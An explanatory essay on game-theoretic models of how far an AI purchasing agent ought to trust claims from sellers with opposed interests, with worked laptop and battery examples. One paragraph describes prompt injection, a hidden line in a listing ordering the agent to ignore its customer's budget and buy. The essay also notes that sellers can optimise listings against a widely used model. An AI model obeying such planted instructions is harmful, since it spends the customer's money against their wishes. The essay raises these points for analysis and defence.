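# How far AI systems should discount messages from senders with opposed interests

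## What a claim from an interested sender is worth

Economists use "strategic communication" to mean the exchange of information between parties whose interests may differ. In the basic model, the sender-receiver game, a sender who knows something the receiver does not chooses a message, and the receiver reads it and then acts in a way that affects both. The philosopher David Lewis introduced such games with a story in which both sides want the same thing. A sexton hangs lanterns in a belfry to tell Paul Revere how the British are coming. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied senders who would gain by exaggerating. Blume, Lai and Lim trace the large literature that followed, on subjects from stock reports to legislative debate, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (2017).

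In most of that literature the receiver is a person or a firm, but it can now be an AI system that reads what sellers have written and spends a customer's money. In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" in November 2026 that lets AI agents pay for goods within limits the customer sets. Visa had sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many of the failures came from misreading the customer rather than from believing the seller. Only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

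### The seller, the agent and the laptop

Suppose an AI purchasing agent is looking for a laptop and finds a listing from a seller it has never dealt with. The laptop is either good or bad. This is the *state*: the seller knows it and the agent does not. Three in ten laptops of this kind turn out to be good, so the agent starts with a probability of 0.3, its *prior*. The seller writes "this is a good laptop". The agent revises its probability to a new figure, the *posterior*, and then buys or passes. The seller profits from a sale whatever the state. (An agent's "belief" here means no more than the probability it reports, or the one its choices imply.)

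*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI sellers privately decide what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. The AI buyers see the advertised quality, the price, the seller's reputation and whether the product comes with a warrant. They learn the true quality only after paying.

The seller's strategy is a rule for what to say in each state, and the agent's is a rule for what to do after each message. A pair of strategies is an *equilibrium* if neither party would gain by changing its own while the other's stays fixed. Honest trade is not an equilibrium here. If the agent bought whenever it read "good", and sellers used the word only for good laptops, then anyone with a bad laptop would gain by writing "good" too. In equilibrium, sellers write "good" about every laptop and the agent ignores the word.

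*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant, Sally, who wants a demanding post whether or not she has the ability for it, so her claim to have the ability tells her employer nothing. If Sally would be miserable in the post without the ability, the same claim becomes credible because she has no reason to lie. When the sender's and receiver's interests only partly match, as Crawford and Sobel showed, the sender can credibly convey a rough range but not an exact value.

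All of this assumes that the message is *cheap talk*, meaning that it costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and the receiver cannot check it. A *verifiable message* is one whose truth the receiver can establish. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) formally distinguishes the two by which messages are available to the sender. With cheap talk, the same messages are available in every state, so the owner of a bad laptop can type whatever the owner of a good one can. With verifiable information, the available messages depend on the state. If only good laptops pass an independent laboratory's test, the owner of a bad one has no pass certificate to post, though the owner of a good one can still withhold theirs.

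An audited financial statement, an example from *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), is verifiable, like the certificate. Sellers' subjective praise of their own goods is not, so *Persuasive Puffery* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2014) models it as cheap talk. Real listings contain both kinds of claim. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses second-hand car listings as one setting for a game in which AI senders combine claims the receiver can check, at a cost, with claims it cannot. Whether a claim is verifiable can also depend on the reader. An agent that can look up repair records can verify "Battery replaced last year", but the same sentence is cheap talk to an agent without access to them.

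### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should the agent move from 0.3? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, answers most simply in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 0.3 means odds of 0.3/0.7, or 3 to 7. The rule is then a multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the message if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Nothing else about the message matters, since "the likelihood ratios carry the full import of the evidence" (*Inductive Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

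A seller who writes "good" whatever the truth sends that message with probability 1 whether the laptop is good or bad. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 7 and the posterior stays at 0.3. Warmer wording would not help if every seller used it, because a phrase like "the finest machine on the market" would then have a ratio of 1 too. A claim raises the probability that the laptop is good only if some sellers would not have made it had it been false.

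If sellers of bad laptops write "good" only half the time, while sellers of good ones always do, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. The odds that the laptop is good become 6 to 7, which gives a posterior of 6/13, or about 0.46. The claim raises the probability from 0.3 even though it is often a lie.

### Discount and excess credulity

Two measures make it possible to compare receivers. The *discount* a receiver applies to a yes-or-no claim is

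discount = 1 − (posterior − prior) / (1 − prior)

The discount equals (1 − posterior)/(1 − prior), the share of the receiver's original doubt that remains after the message. It is 0 for a receiver that believes the claim outright and 1 for a receiver that gives it no weight. A discount above 1 means the message increased the receiver's doubt.

*Excess credulity* is the amount by which the receiver's belief exceeds what a chosen standard allows. Suppose the agent reads "good" from the seller who always writes it, and its belief rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Its doubt has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.2, so its discount is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, when it should have been 1. Its excess credulity is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Moving from odds of 3:7 to 4:1 takes a likelihood ratio of about 9.3, so the agent has implicitly assumed that the seller praises only about one bad laptop in nine.

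| How often sellers call a bad laptop "good" | Likelihood ratio | Correct posterior | Correct discount | Excess credulity at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Half the time | 2 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| One time in ten | 10 | 0.81 | 0.27 | none |

*The prior is 0.3 throughout, and sellers always call a good laptop "good".*

The same belief of 0.8 is badly wrong in the top row and almost exactly right in the bottom row. The correct discount also depends on the prior. For a likelihood ratio of 2, it is 0.77 when the prior is 0.3 and 0.63 when the prior is 0.6. Two experiments with different priors can therefore produce different discounts for receivers that treat the claim in the same way. Likelihood ratios are safer to compare where the data allow it.

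Work on AI shoppers shows why a standard is needed. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed language models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added one sentence of sales copy to one of them, and asked which to recommend. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The increase, or premium, measures what the sentence is worth to the seller. At equal prices, six of the sentences they tested each won at least 95% of choices, so counting wins could hardly tell them apart, but their premiums ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price.

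The models included older ones such as GPT-4o, so the particular figures may not hold for current systems. Interpreting the figures is a harder problem. Buecheler and colleagues caution that influence does not by itself show an irrational bias, because a sentence such as "chosen by over 1,000 customers" may carry information. Whether a model that pays extra for it is gullible depends on how often sellers make that claim falsely, which the model cannot learn from the listing. Some of their other cues only rephrase a fact, such as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", and paying extra because of the wording is easier to call a mistake.

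### The no-message payoff

Beliefs can be hard to observe, so a second test uses money, which is easier to observe. Suppose a good laptop leaves the customer $300 better off after paying, a bad one leaves the customer $200 worse off, and passing changes nothing. Buying pays on average only if the probability of a good laptop is above 0.4. At 0.3 the agent should pass, and it earns $0. This $0 is its *no-message payoff*, the amount it gets by acting on its prior and any evidence of its own.

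A receiver that knows the sender's strategy and responds rationally cannot do worse than this on average. The result comes from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Write P(s) for the prior probability of state s, P(m|s) for the probability of message m in that state, and U(a,s) for the payoff of act a. The two average payoffs are

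after reading: Σₘ maxₐ Σₛ P(m|s) P(s) U(a,s)

without reading: maxₐ Σₘ Σₛ P(m|s) P(s) U(a,s)

A receiver that reads messages before acting can choose a different act for each one, while a receiver that doesn't read them must choose a single act for all of them. Since the reader could also ignore the messages and choose that same act every time, reading cannot lower its average payoff.

In the laptop market, an agent that knows sellers praise every good machine and half of the bad ones will buy when a seller says "good". It earns an average of 0.3 × $300 − 0.35 × $200 = $20 per laptop considered, compared with $0 if it received no messages and bought nothing. If a seller always says "good" and the agent raises its probability that the laptop is good to 0.8 each time, it buys everything and averages 0.3 × $300 − 0.7 × $200 = −$50, which is worse than receiving no messages. If a receiver chooses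 the best act given its beliefs but averages less than it would without messages, it has given them the wrong weight.

The test can detect too much trust but not too much distrust. An agent that ignores the half-honest sellers forgoes $20 a laptop, but its earnings of $0 never fall below the floor. The test can also miss small errors of belief. An agent that moves from 0.3 to 0.38 for no good reason still declines the laptop and loses nothing. The floor applies to average earnings, so a single bad purchase proves little.

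Good's theorem also assumes, as Skyrms points out, that the decision maker is certain of updating by Bayes' rule and then choosing the best act. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth objects that someone who thinks they might update badly can be rational to refuse free information. If a charming stranger at the racetrack offers an opinion on the horses, for example, you could listen and then disregard it, but only if you trust yourself to. Neth adds that Good's argument does not apply to deciding whether *someone else* should learn more before choosing. A customer makes this kind of decision when choosing which parts of a listing the agent will read. Hiding the sales copy from a credulous agent may be sensible, even though an ideal agent would lose nothing by reading it.

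### Four standards

So far we have taken the likelihood ratio as given. In practice the receiver has to determine it, and there are four standards for doing so, each of which assumes the receiver knows different things.

An agent that gives the claim no weight treats the likelihood ratio as 1 and keeps its probability at 0.3. It has to know that the seller wants the sale in either state and that the claim is free to make and can't be checked. It doesn't need data on how often sellers lie, because the ratio of 1 follows from the equilibrium argument.

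**An agent should assume the worst about what a sender left unproved** if it knows what the sender could have shown and that showing it would have been easy. If any owner of a good laptop could have posted the laboratory's certificate, the agent should lower its probability that a laptop listed without one is good to below 0.3. This puts pressure on one sender after another to disclose, which economists call *unraveling*.

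Often the receiver cannot tell whether the sender's interests are opposed to its own. It then has to discount the message by the sender's probable motive, which means estimating how likely the sender is to be honest or self-serving and what each kind of sender would say. Farrell and Rabin describe people doing something similar in ordinary talk, starting from the usual meaning of the words and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?"

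**Best reply to senders as they behave.** The agent needs a record of what sellers said and how the laptops turned out, but not a theory of motives. If sellers in the record praise half of the bad machines, the right posterior is 0.46, whatever equilibrium theory predicts. Actual behavior may differ from that prediction, since Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests.

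The standards can give different results for the same receiver. An agent at 0.46 shows excess credulity of 0.16 if the standard is to give the claim no weight, and none if the standard is the sales record.

All four treat a message as evidence, which the receiver weighs by its own rule and for its own goals. A seller can instead hide a line in a listing that orders the agent to ignore its customer's budget and buy at once, a technique known as prompt injection. An agent that obeys is following someone else's instructions rather than overestimating the laptop, and no likelihood ratio describes that failure. Mahmud and colleagues therefore exclude such messages from their game as manipulation outside the intended interaction. Defending against them is a computer security problem, and a receiver that solved it completely could still believe every seller who writes "good".

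## Giving no weight to free claims from an opposed sender

A seller who profits from every sale is an extreme case. Many senders would like to mislead the receiver only a little. A contractor wants a budget somewhat larger than the job needs. A seller who must refund disappointed customers wants the buyer to expect slightly more than the truth, but not so much more that the buyer returns the laptop. Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model allows the gap between the sender's and receiver's interests to be any size. It can be used to calculate how large the gap must be before the receiver should stop listening, and how much the receiver should believe when the gap is smaller.

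### Why a slightly biased seller cannot simply be honest

Take one number that the seller knows and the purchasing agent does not, such as the remaining capacity of a used laptop's battery, on a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (as new). Before any message, the agent considers every value on the scale equally likely. It reads what the seller writes and settles on an estimate, *a*. If the true state is θ, the two sides' losses are

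agent's loss: (a − θ)²

seller's loss: (a − θ − b)²

The agent does best when its estimate is θ, and the seller does best when the agent's estimate is θ + b. The agent knows b, the seller's *bias*, and the message is cheap talk. With no message, the agent's best estimate is 0.5 and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

Suppose b is 0.05, the seller reports the truth, and the agent believes it. A seller whose battery is at 0.60 would then do better to report 0.65, because that produces the estimate it wants. If the agent responded by subtracting 0.05 from every report, the seller would add 0.10. Whatever amount the agent subtracts, the seller gains by adding 0.05 more than that, so the exaggeration keeps growing until reports reach the top of the scale.

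Language models in the seller's position tend to exaggerate without allowing for the receiver's correction. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the state, the bias b and the payoff rule, and asked for a message. Most of the models announced the state plus their bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports lay within 0.002 of that sum. An agent that knew b could subtract it and recover the truth, so the exaggeration would gain the sender nothing. This strategy is also not an equilibrium, because a sender that expected the subtraction would exaggerate more.

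### From the indifferent seller to the intervals

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the scale divides into intervals and the seller reveals only which interval the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired it, so the theorem stands.

The lengths of the intervals follow from one seller, the one whose battery lies exactly on the cut between two of them. This seller must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred the upper one, sellers just below the cut would prefer it too, and the cut would be in the wrong place. Let L be the length of the interval below the cut and L′ the length of the one above. The agent knows only the interval, so it chooses the midpoint. The lower message therefore produces an estimate L/2 below the cut, and the upper message an estimate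 L′/2 above it. The seller wants an estimate b above the cut, which lies L/2 + b from the first and L′/2 − b from the second. Setting the distances equal gives

L′ = L + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L₁, their lengths must add up to the whole scale:

N·L₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L₁ has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

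At b = 0.05 this product is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so at most three intervals are possible. The lowest has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133, and the next two have lengths 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. Within an interval of length L the agent's expected loss is L²/12, and the state falls there with probability L, so each interval adds L³/12 to the total. That total is 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 when there is no message. At b = 0.1 only two intervals fit, with a cut at 0.3, and the loss is 0.0308. At b = 0.25 the lower of two intervals would have length zero, so the agent can learn nothing from the seller's message.

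| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Estimate after the most favorable message | Agent's expected loss | Share of the no-message loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.87 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.0159 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.0308 | 63% |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.0433 | 48% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.0608 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0% |

*One seller, one message, and the equilibrium with the most intervals.*

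A bias of a twentieth of the scale (b = 0.05) still leaves four-fifths of the value of honest communication, so a seller's interest in the outcome is a poor reason on its own to ignore its messages. A seller's admissions are also more informative than its boasts. The agent can place a battery below 0.133 quite precisely, but sellers with batteries at 0.5 and 0.95 send the same message, and the agent should estimate 0.73 for both.

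The table assumes a single message, but AI agents can hold a conversation. Wolitzky works through a result of Vijay Krishna and John Morgan for b = 0.1. The seller first says whether the battery is above or below 0.2. If it is above, a random draw lets the seller say, with probability 5/9, whether it is above or below 0.4. Neither side can rig the draw, because both name a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment and the last two digits of the sum decide the outcome. Some sellers with weak batteries now admit it at the first step, because otherwise the conversation might stop with the agent knowing only that the battery is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. The agent's expected loss falls slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and even a trusted go-between could not lower it further at this bias.

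More rounds of conversation raise the bias at which talk becomes useless. Krishna and Morgan's constructions do better than a single message at biases up to about 0.35, beyond the 0.25 in the table. When Wolitzky lectured in 2024, it was still an open question whether conversation alone could convey any information at biases above 0.35.

### A seller who wants the sale whatever the truth

When b is large enough, the estimate the seller wants is always above the top of the scale, so the seller prefers the highest estimate in every state. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) extends the argument about sellers who all write "good" to any case in which senders rank the receiver's actions in the same order, regardless of what they know. No sender would choose a message that led to a less preferred action, so in equilibrium the receiver takes the same action whatever the message.

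An agent that updates correctly has posteriors that average back to its prior, so a message can raise its opinion of the laptop only if some other message lowers it. When the agent can only buy or pass, a seller would never send a message that lowers that opinion far enough to lose a sale. Lipnowski and Ravid (2017) show in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* that a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state can never get a better result through talk in this kind of choice.

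Their result concerns the agent's actions, and its beliefs can still shift. Suppose the agent again starts with a 0.3 probability that the laptop is good and buys only above 0.4. Owners of good laptops always write "superb", and owners of bad ones write it four times in five. After "superb" the agent's probability is 0.35, and after anything else it is 0. The agent doesn't buy in either case, so no seller has a reason to change its wording. This is an equilibrium in which the message is informative but has no value to the agent, because it doesn't affect the decision. A rise in a model's belief from 0.30 to 0.35 is therefore not necessarily a mistake. But if the same message moves the model from passing to buying, no equilibrium of this game can justify the purchase.

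For this seller, the case for giving the message zero weight is strong. An agent that ignores the message guarantees itself the payoff it would get without one, whoever the seller is, even if the seller has studied how the agent responds. This protection matters more for AI agents than for human shoppers because a seller can test hundreds of draft listings on a widely used model and keep the one that misleads it.

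### Babbling and the choice among equilibria

In a *babbling* equilibrium, messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Sobel shows that every cheap-talk game that has an equilibrium has a babbling one. If the agent ignores the listing, the seller loses nothing by writing it at random, and if the listing is random, the agent is right to ignore it. This reasoning doesn't depend on a conflict of interest. Even Paul Revere and the sexton, who were on the same side, could have been in a babbling equilibrium, with the sexton hanging lanterns at random and Revere ignoring them.

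The claim that zero weight is "what equilibrium theory recommends" is ambiguous whenever the bias is small, because there is more than one equilibrium. At b = 0.05 there are three, with one, two and three intervals, and the agent's expected losses in them are 0.0833, 0.0233 and 0.0159. After the most favorable message, its estimate should be 0.50 in the first, 0.70 in the second and 0.73 in the third. If a language model answers 0.73 after reading such a message, it matches the three-interval equilibrium but overestimates the battery by 0.23 relative to the one-interval (babbling) equilibrium, so anyone who scores a model against equilibrium theory has to specify which equilibrium they are using.

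Crawford and Sobel favored the equilibrium with the most intervals, partly because both sides prefer it before the seller learns the state. In the quadratic model, the seller's expected loss is always the agent's plus b², so whatever reduces one reduces the other. But this agreement doesn't guarantee that the two sides will reach that equilibrium, and the usual tools for discarding implausible equilibria don't help here. Those tools limit what a receiver may believe after a message nobody was expected to send. As Blume and colleagues explain, cheap talk need not leave any message unsent, because senders can use the spare ones as synonyms.

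Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, proposed a different test. An equilibrium fails if the sender in the lowest state would rather prove how low the state is, if it could. At b = 0.1, a seller with a dead battery wants an estimate of 0.1. Babbling gives it 0.5, while proving the battery was dead would give it 0, which is much closer to what it wants, so babbling fails. With two intervals, the same seller gets the midpoint of the lower one, 0.15, which it prefers to 0. Under a regularity condition that the uniform-quadratic model meets, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. Chen and colleagues defend the test by adding a few senders who always tell the truth and receivers who always believe what they are told, or a small penalty for lying, and letting these shrink toward zero. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication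 in Cheap-Talk Games*, show that players who repeatedly adjust to each other converge on an informative equilibrium if higher states always go with higher messages, and higher messages with higher actions.

These are good arguments against treating babbling as the default between parties whose interests nearly match, but they are weaker for an agent that meets a seller once. Blume and colleagues suspect that players have less to coordinate on here than Revere and the sexton did, since nobody would naturally describe a battery as "somewhere above 0.467". When the bias is small, then, zero is best read as the least weight an agent could reasonably give a claim. With a single message and b at 0.25 or above, babbling is the only equilibrium.

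### When "A is better than B" is credible

All of these results concern a single quantity. Give the seller two laptops, and "ignore opposed senders" becomes bad advice.

Suppose laptops A and B are each good with probability 0.3, independently, and the seller earns the same profit on either. The customer needs only one. As before, a good laptop leaves the customer $300 better off and a bad one $200 worse off. The seller writes "A is better than B" if only A is good and "B is better than A" if only B is good. If they are equal, it tosses a coin to choose the message. The laptop it calls better is bad only when both are, so it is good with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. This is above the break-even probability of 0.4, so the agent buys it, and the customer gains $55 on average. Without the message, the agent would buy neither laptop and the customer would gain nothing. The seller can't do better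 by naming the wrong laptop, because it makes one sale either way.

The seller still wants a sale just as much, and "A is good" would still have a likelihood ratio of 1. The comparison has a ratio of about 2.4 and should be discounted by 0.70. It is credible because it praises A by making B look worse, and after reading it the agent should put the probability that B is good at only 0.09. The agent should therefore give no weight to claims the seller would make in every state, but it can be wrong to ignore the seller's other claims.

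Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, work through a version in which the value to the buyer of each of two products, and of buying nothing, can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the buyer knows the value of buying nothing. Without communication, the seller makes a sale half the time. If the seller says which product is better, the buyer's estimates become 2/3 for that product and 1/3 for the other, and the chance of a sale rises to 2/3. The buyer's expected payoff also rises, from 0.625 to 0.722.

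Equal profits keep the example simple, but Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some credible comparison exists even when the sender cares far more about one item than the other. They describe a news network that wants its audience to think two political scandals are serious, and gains four times as much from the first as from the second. The seriousness of the two scandals can be plotted as a point in a square, with a line through the center, and the network reports only which side of the line the point is on. If the line separates "the first is worse" from "the second is worse", the network always reports that the first is worse. Rotating the line half a turn swaps the two sides and so reverses the network's preference between the reports, which means that at some angle in between the network must be indifferent. If the seriousness of each scandal is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the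 audience's estimates at that angle are 0.56 for the first scandal and 0.26 for the second after one report, and 0.44 and 0.74 after the other. Both reports are worth the same to the network because the one that favors the first scandal raises its estimate only slightly, while the other raises the estimate for the second scandal much more.

With a single scandal, only a point separates "serious" from "not serious", so there is no line to rotate, and the network always prefers to report "serious". The proof also requires that the audience know the network's preferences and that those preferences not depend on the truth.

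Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) extend the idea to any sender of this kind and explain where the credibility comes from. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. Exactly one reform is good, each with probability 0.5, and the lawmaker passes a reform only if at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 otherwise. If the lawmaker took every recommendation at face value, the think tank would always recommend reform 2.

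The think tank can gain credibility by making its recommendations of reform 2, the one it prefers, less reliable. In equilibrium it recommends reform 2 whenever that is the good one, and also a third of the time when it is not. A recommendation of reform 2 then makes the lawmaker exactly 75% sure that reform 2 is good, and the lawmaker acts on it half the time. This is worth 1 to the think tank on average, the same as recommending reform 1 and having it pass for certain. The lawmaker should apply a discount of 0.5 to a recommendation of reform 2 and 0 to a recommendation of reform 1. If a good reform is worth 1 to the lawmaker and a bad one is worth -3, the lawmaker averages 1/3, compared with 0 for acting alone and 1 with an honest adviser.

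Lipnowski and Ravid show that a broker who earns a fee on every trade can credibly tell an investor whether to hold more or less of an asset, because the broker earns the fee whether the investor buys or sells.

### How fragile comparisons are

A comparison loses credibility if one answer is more likely to produce a sale. Suppose the agent starts with B at 0.2 instead of 0.3, perhaps because it doesn't know the brand, and sellers still toss a fair coin when the two laptops are equal. "A is better" now brings A to 0.49, but "B is better" brings B only to 0.38, and the agent doesn't buy. Sellers would then name A even when only B was good. The comparison can become credible again only if sellers with two bad laptops name B less often, so that "B is better" remains persuasive. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik study advisers who agree with the decision maker about which option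 is best but dislike the choice of doing nothing. They find that this distortion is unavoidable once the disagreement about doing nothing is more than trivial.

A deeper worry is that the sender in these equilibria is exactly indifferent between its messages, so, as *Robust Communication* (2025) notes, it has no incentive to be honest. Wolitzky adds that if senders had slight private preferences among the outcomes, those preferences, rather than the truth, would presumably determine their messages. In the two-laptop example, if every seller earned a dollar more on one of its machines for reasons unrelated to quality, and the agent couldn't tell which, each seller would name that machine and the comparison would be worthless. If profits were equal but the sellers slightly disliked lying, they would all tell the truth.

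Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that communication survives if only a small share of senders have a different bias. If one seller in ten always pushed A, for example, "A is better" would still bring A to 0.47, and the agent would still buy. In *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin extend Crawford and Sobel's model to several dimensions and find that, when the conflict is large enough, informative equilibria depend on assumptions that must hold exactly. Chakraborty and Harbaugh reply that as the biases grow, a sender's incentive to depart from their equilibria shrinks toward zero, which helps if senders ignore very small gains. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) considers a receiver with a little private information and finds that the damage depends on the problem, and that in some cases the sender can do as well as before.

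An AI agent needs to know a seller's margins to judge which of the seller's claims deserve weight. If a shop's AI assistant earns the same fee on every sale, it has no incentive to favor one laptop over another, so the agent can use its advice on which one to buy. Its advice on whether to buy a laptop at all is useless, because it gains from any sale. If the agent can't see how the fee varies between products, the advice on which laptop to buy may deserve no weight either.

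### Two biased senders

A second sender can help even if it is as biased as the first. Battaglini (2002) proves in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that two senders can generally reveal all of an unknown that has several dimensions, however large their conflicts with the receiver.

Suppose the agent wants to estimate the quality of a laptop's battery and screen, and two suppliers know the truth about both. The battery supplier wants the battery estimate to be far too high but the screen estimate to be accurate. The screen supplier wants the reverse. So the agent asks each supplier about the other's component. Each supplier then has no influence over the estimate it wants to inflate and no reason to lie about the other one. If a supplier wants to inflate both estimates by different amounts, there is still some combination of the two that it doesn't want to distort, and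 the agent asks about that. The agent can work out both qualities from two such answers as long as the suppliers' biases point in different directions. If both suppliers want to inflate the same mix of qualities, their answers give the same information, and the agent never learns about that mix.

With only one quantity to estimate, the agent has to rely on the senders to check each other. It could threaten to respond to any disagreement with an extreme estimate that both dislike, which would keep both honest in principle. Battaglini objects that senders sometimes make mistakes. If there is even a tiny chance that one has misread the state, they may disagree honestly, and the agent can no longer justify that response. When the biases are large, the senders then no longer fully reveal the state.

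Full revelation in several dimensions also has a weakness, which Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi identified in 2008. Battaglini's construction needs an unbounded scale. On a bounded scale, some combinations of answers are impossible, so a sender can distort its answer about the screen to allow a higher figure for the battery. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that in many bounded cases no fully revealing equilibrium is robust to small mistakes. Wolitzky thinks it more realistic that several biased senders reveal part of the truth, and notes that theorists have done little work on how much they reveal.

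## Assuming the worst about what was left unproved

When a seller can prove its claims, the agent can learn even from the seller's silence. Suppose a laboratory grades used laptops from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and every seller has a certificate of its laptop's grade, which it can post or withhold but can't forge. The five grades are equally common, and the agent pays more for a laptop when it estimates a higher grade. What grade should the agent expect when a listing has no certificate?

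### Unraveling, grade by grade

If every seller stays silent, the agent's best estimate is the average grade, 3. Owners of grade 5 laptops would earn more by posting their certificates, and once they do, the average among the silent sellers drops to 2.5. That gives owners of grade 4 laptops a reason to post, and so on down the scale.

| Grades still silent | Agent's estimate after silence | Best-placed seller who gains by posting |
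|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3.0 | Grade 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | Grade 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.0 | Grade 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Grade 2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | None |

Only the owner of a grade 1 laptop gains nothing by proving its grade, so the agent should assume that a seller who offers no proof has a grade 1 laptop. No time has to pass between the rows, because sellers can work through the whole argument before they post anything.

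The same reasoning applies to statements that are true but vague. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The buyer should therefore assume the worst quality consistent with the statement. This argument requires no past dealings with the seller and holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, so it is useful to an agent buying from strangers.

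Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version by averaging. Any seller can prove its exact quality, so in equilibrium no seller leaves the buyer with an estimate below the truth. A rational buyer's estimates are also correct on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high, and the buyer always learns the truth. The model also has a babbling equilibrium, but Milgrom rules it out because the buyer would have to ignore precise proof that bears on its decision.

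The laptop in the earlier example is good with probability 0.3. If every owner of a good laptop could post a pass certificate for free, a laptop without one must be bad. The agent's probability should then fall to 0, which is a discount of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. An agent that ignores the seller's praise and stays at 0.3 still has excess credulity of 0.3, because it has overlooked the missing certificate.

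### What the agent has to know

The argument depends on the agent knowing that the seller has the evidence and can show it at no cost. The agent must also be able to tell when a statement is false. Grossman adds that if a seller could have guaranteed a claim and didn't, the buyer should treat the claim as if the seller had never made it.

Finally, the agent must know which way the seller wants to push its estimate. If some sellers want it to expect a large screen and others a small one, the agent has no obvious worst case to assume when a listing omits the screen size. And sometimes the sender gains nothing from proving the truth. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, consider a buyer who could prove to a monopolist how much it values a product. The monopolist would then charge exactly that amount, so buyers with both high and low values have reason to stay vague,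 and many patterns of disclosure can be equilibria.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts ask when competition between senders can partly replace the receiver's skepticism. If the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed, the receiver needs less strategic sophistication and less knowledge of which facts matter. A rival with a certificate showing that the other seller's hinge is cracked will post it, even if the agent didn't think to ask about hinges. In other settings, the receiver needs both competition and skepticism.

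### When the seller may have no proof

Most real listings don't meet the first condition, since the agent can't be sure a certificate exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied this problem in company managers who keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or never had one.

In the used battery example, capacity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. With probability q, the seller has a certificate showing the exact capacity. Otherwise, it has no certificate and cannot prove that it lacks one. The agent knows q, which does not depend on the battery's capacity.

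Let t be the agent's estimate after silence. A seller with a certificate posts it if the battery is better than t and hides it if the battery is worse. Silent listings therefore come from two groups. Sellers with no certificate make up a share 1 − q of all sellers, and their batteries average 1/2. Sellers hiding a certificate make up a share qt, and their batteries average t/2. The agent's estimate must equal the average over both groups:

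t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

This t is both the seller's threshold for disclosure and the agent's correct estimate after silence. By the same algebra, the share of sellers who stay silent is √(1 − q).

| Chance the seller has a certificate (q) | Correct estimate after silence | Share of all sellers who are silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding a certificate |
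|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even a small chance that a seller has no certificate should keep the agent from assuming the worst about silence. If 99 sellers in 100 hold a certificate, the agent should estimate 0.09 after silence rather than 0. For the laptop that is either good or bad, where only good ones can earn a certificate, the likelihood ratio of a missing certificate is 1 − q. The agent's probability that the laptop is good should fall from 0.3 to 0.18 when q is 0.5, and to 0.04 when q is 0.9.

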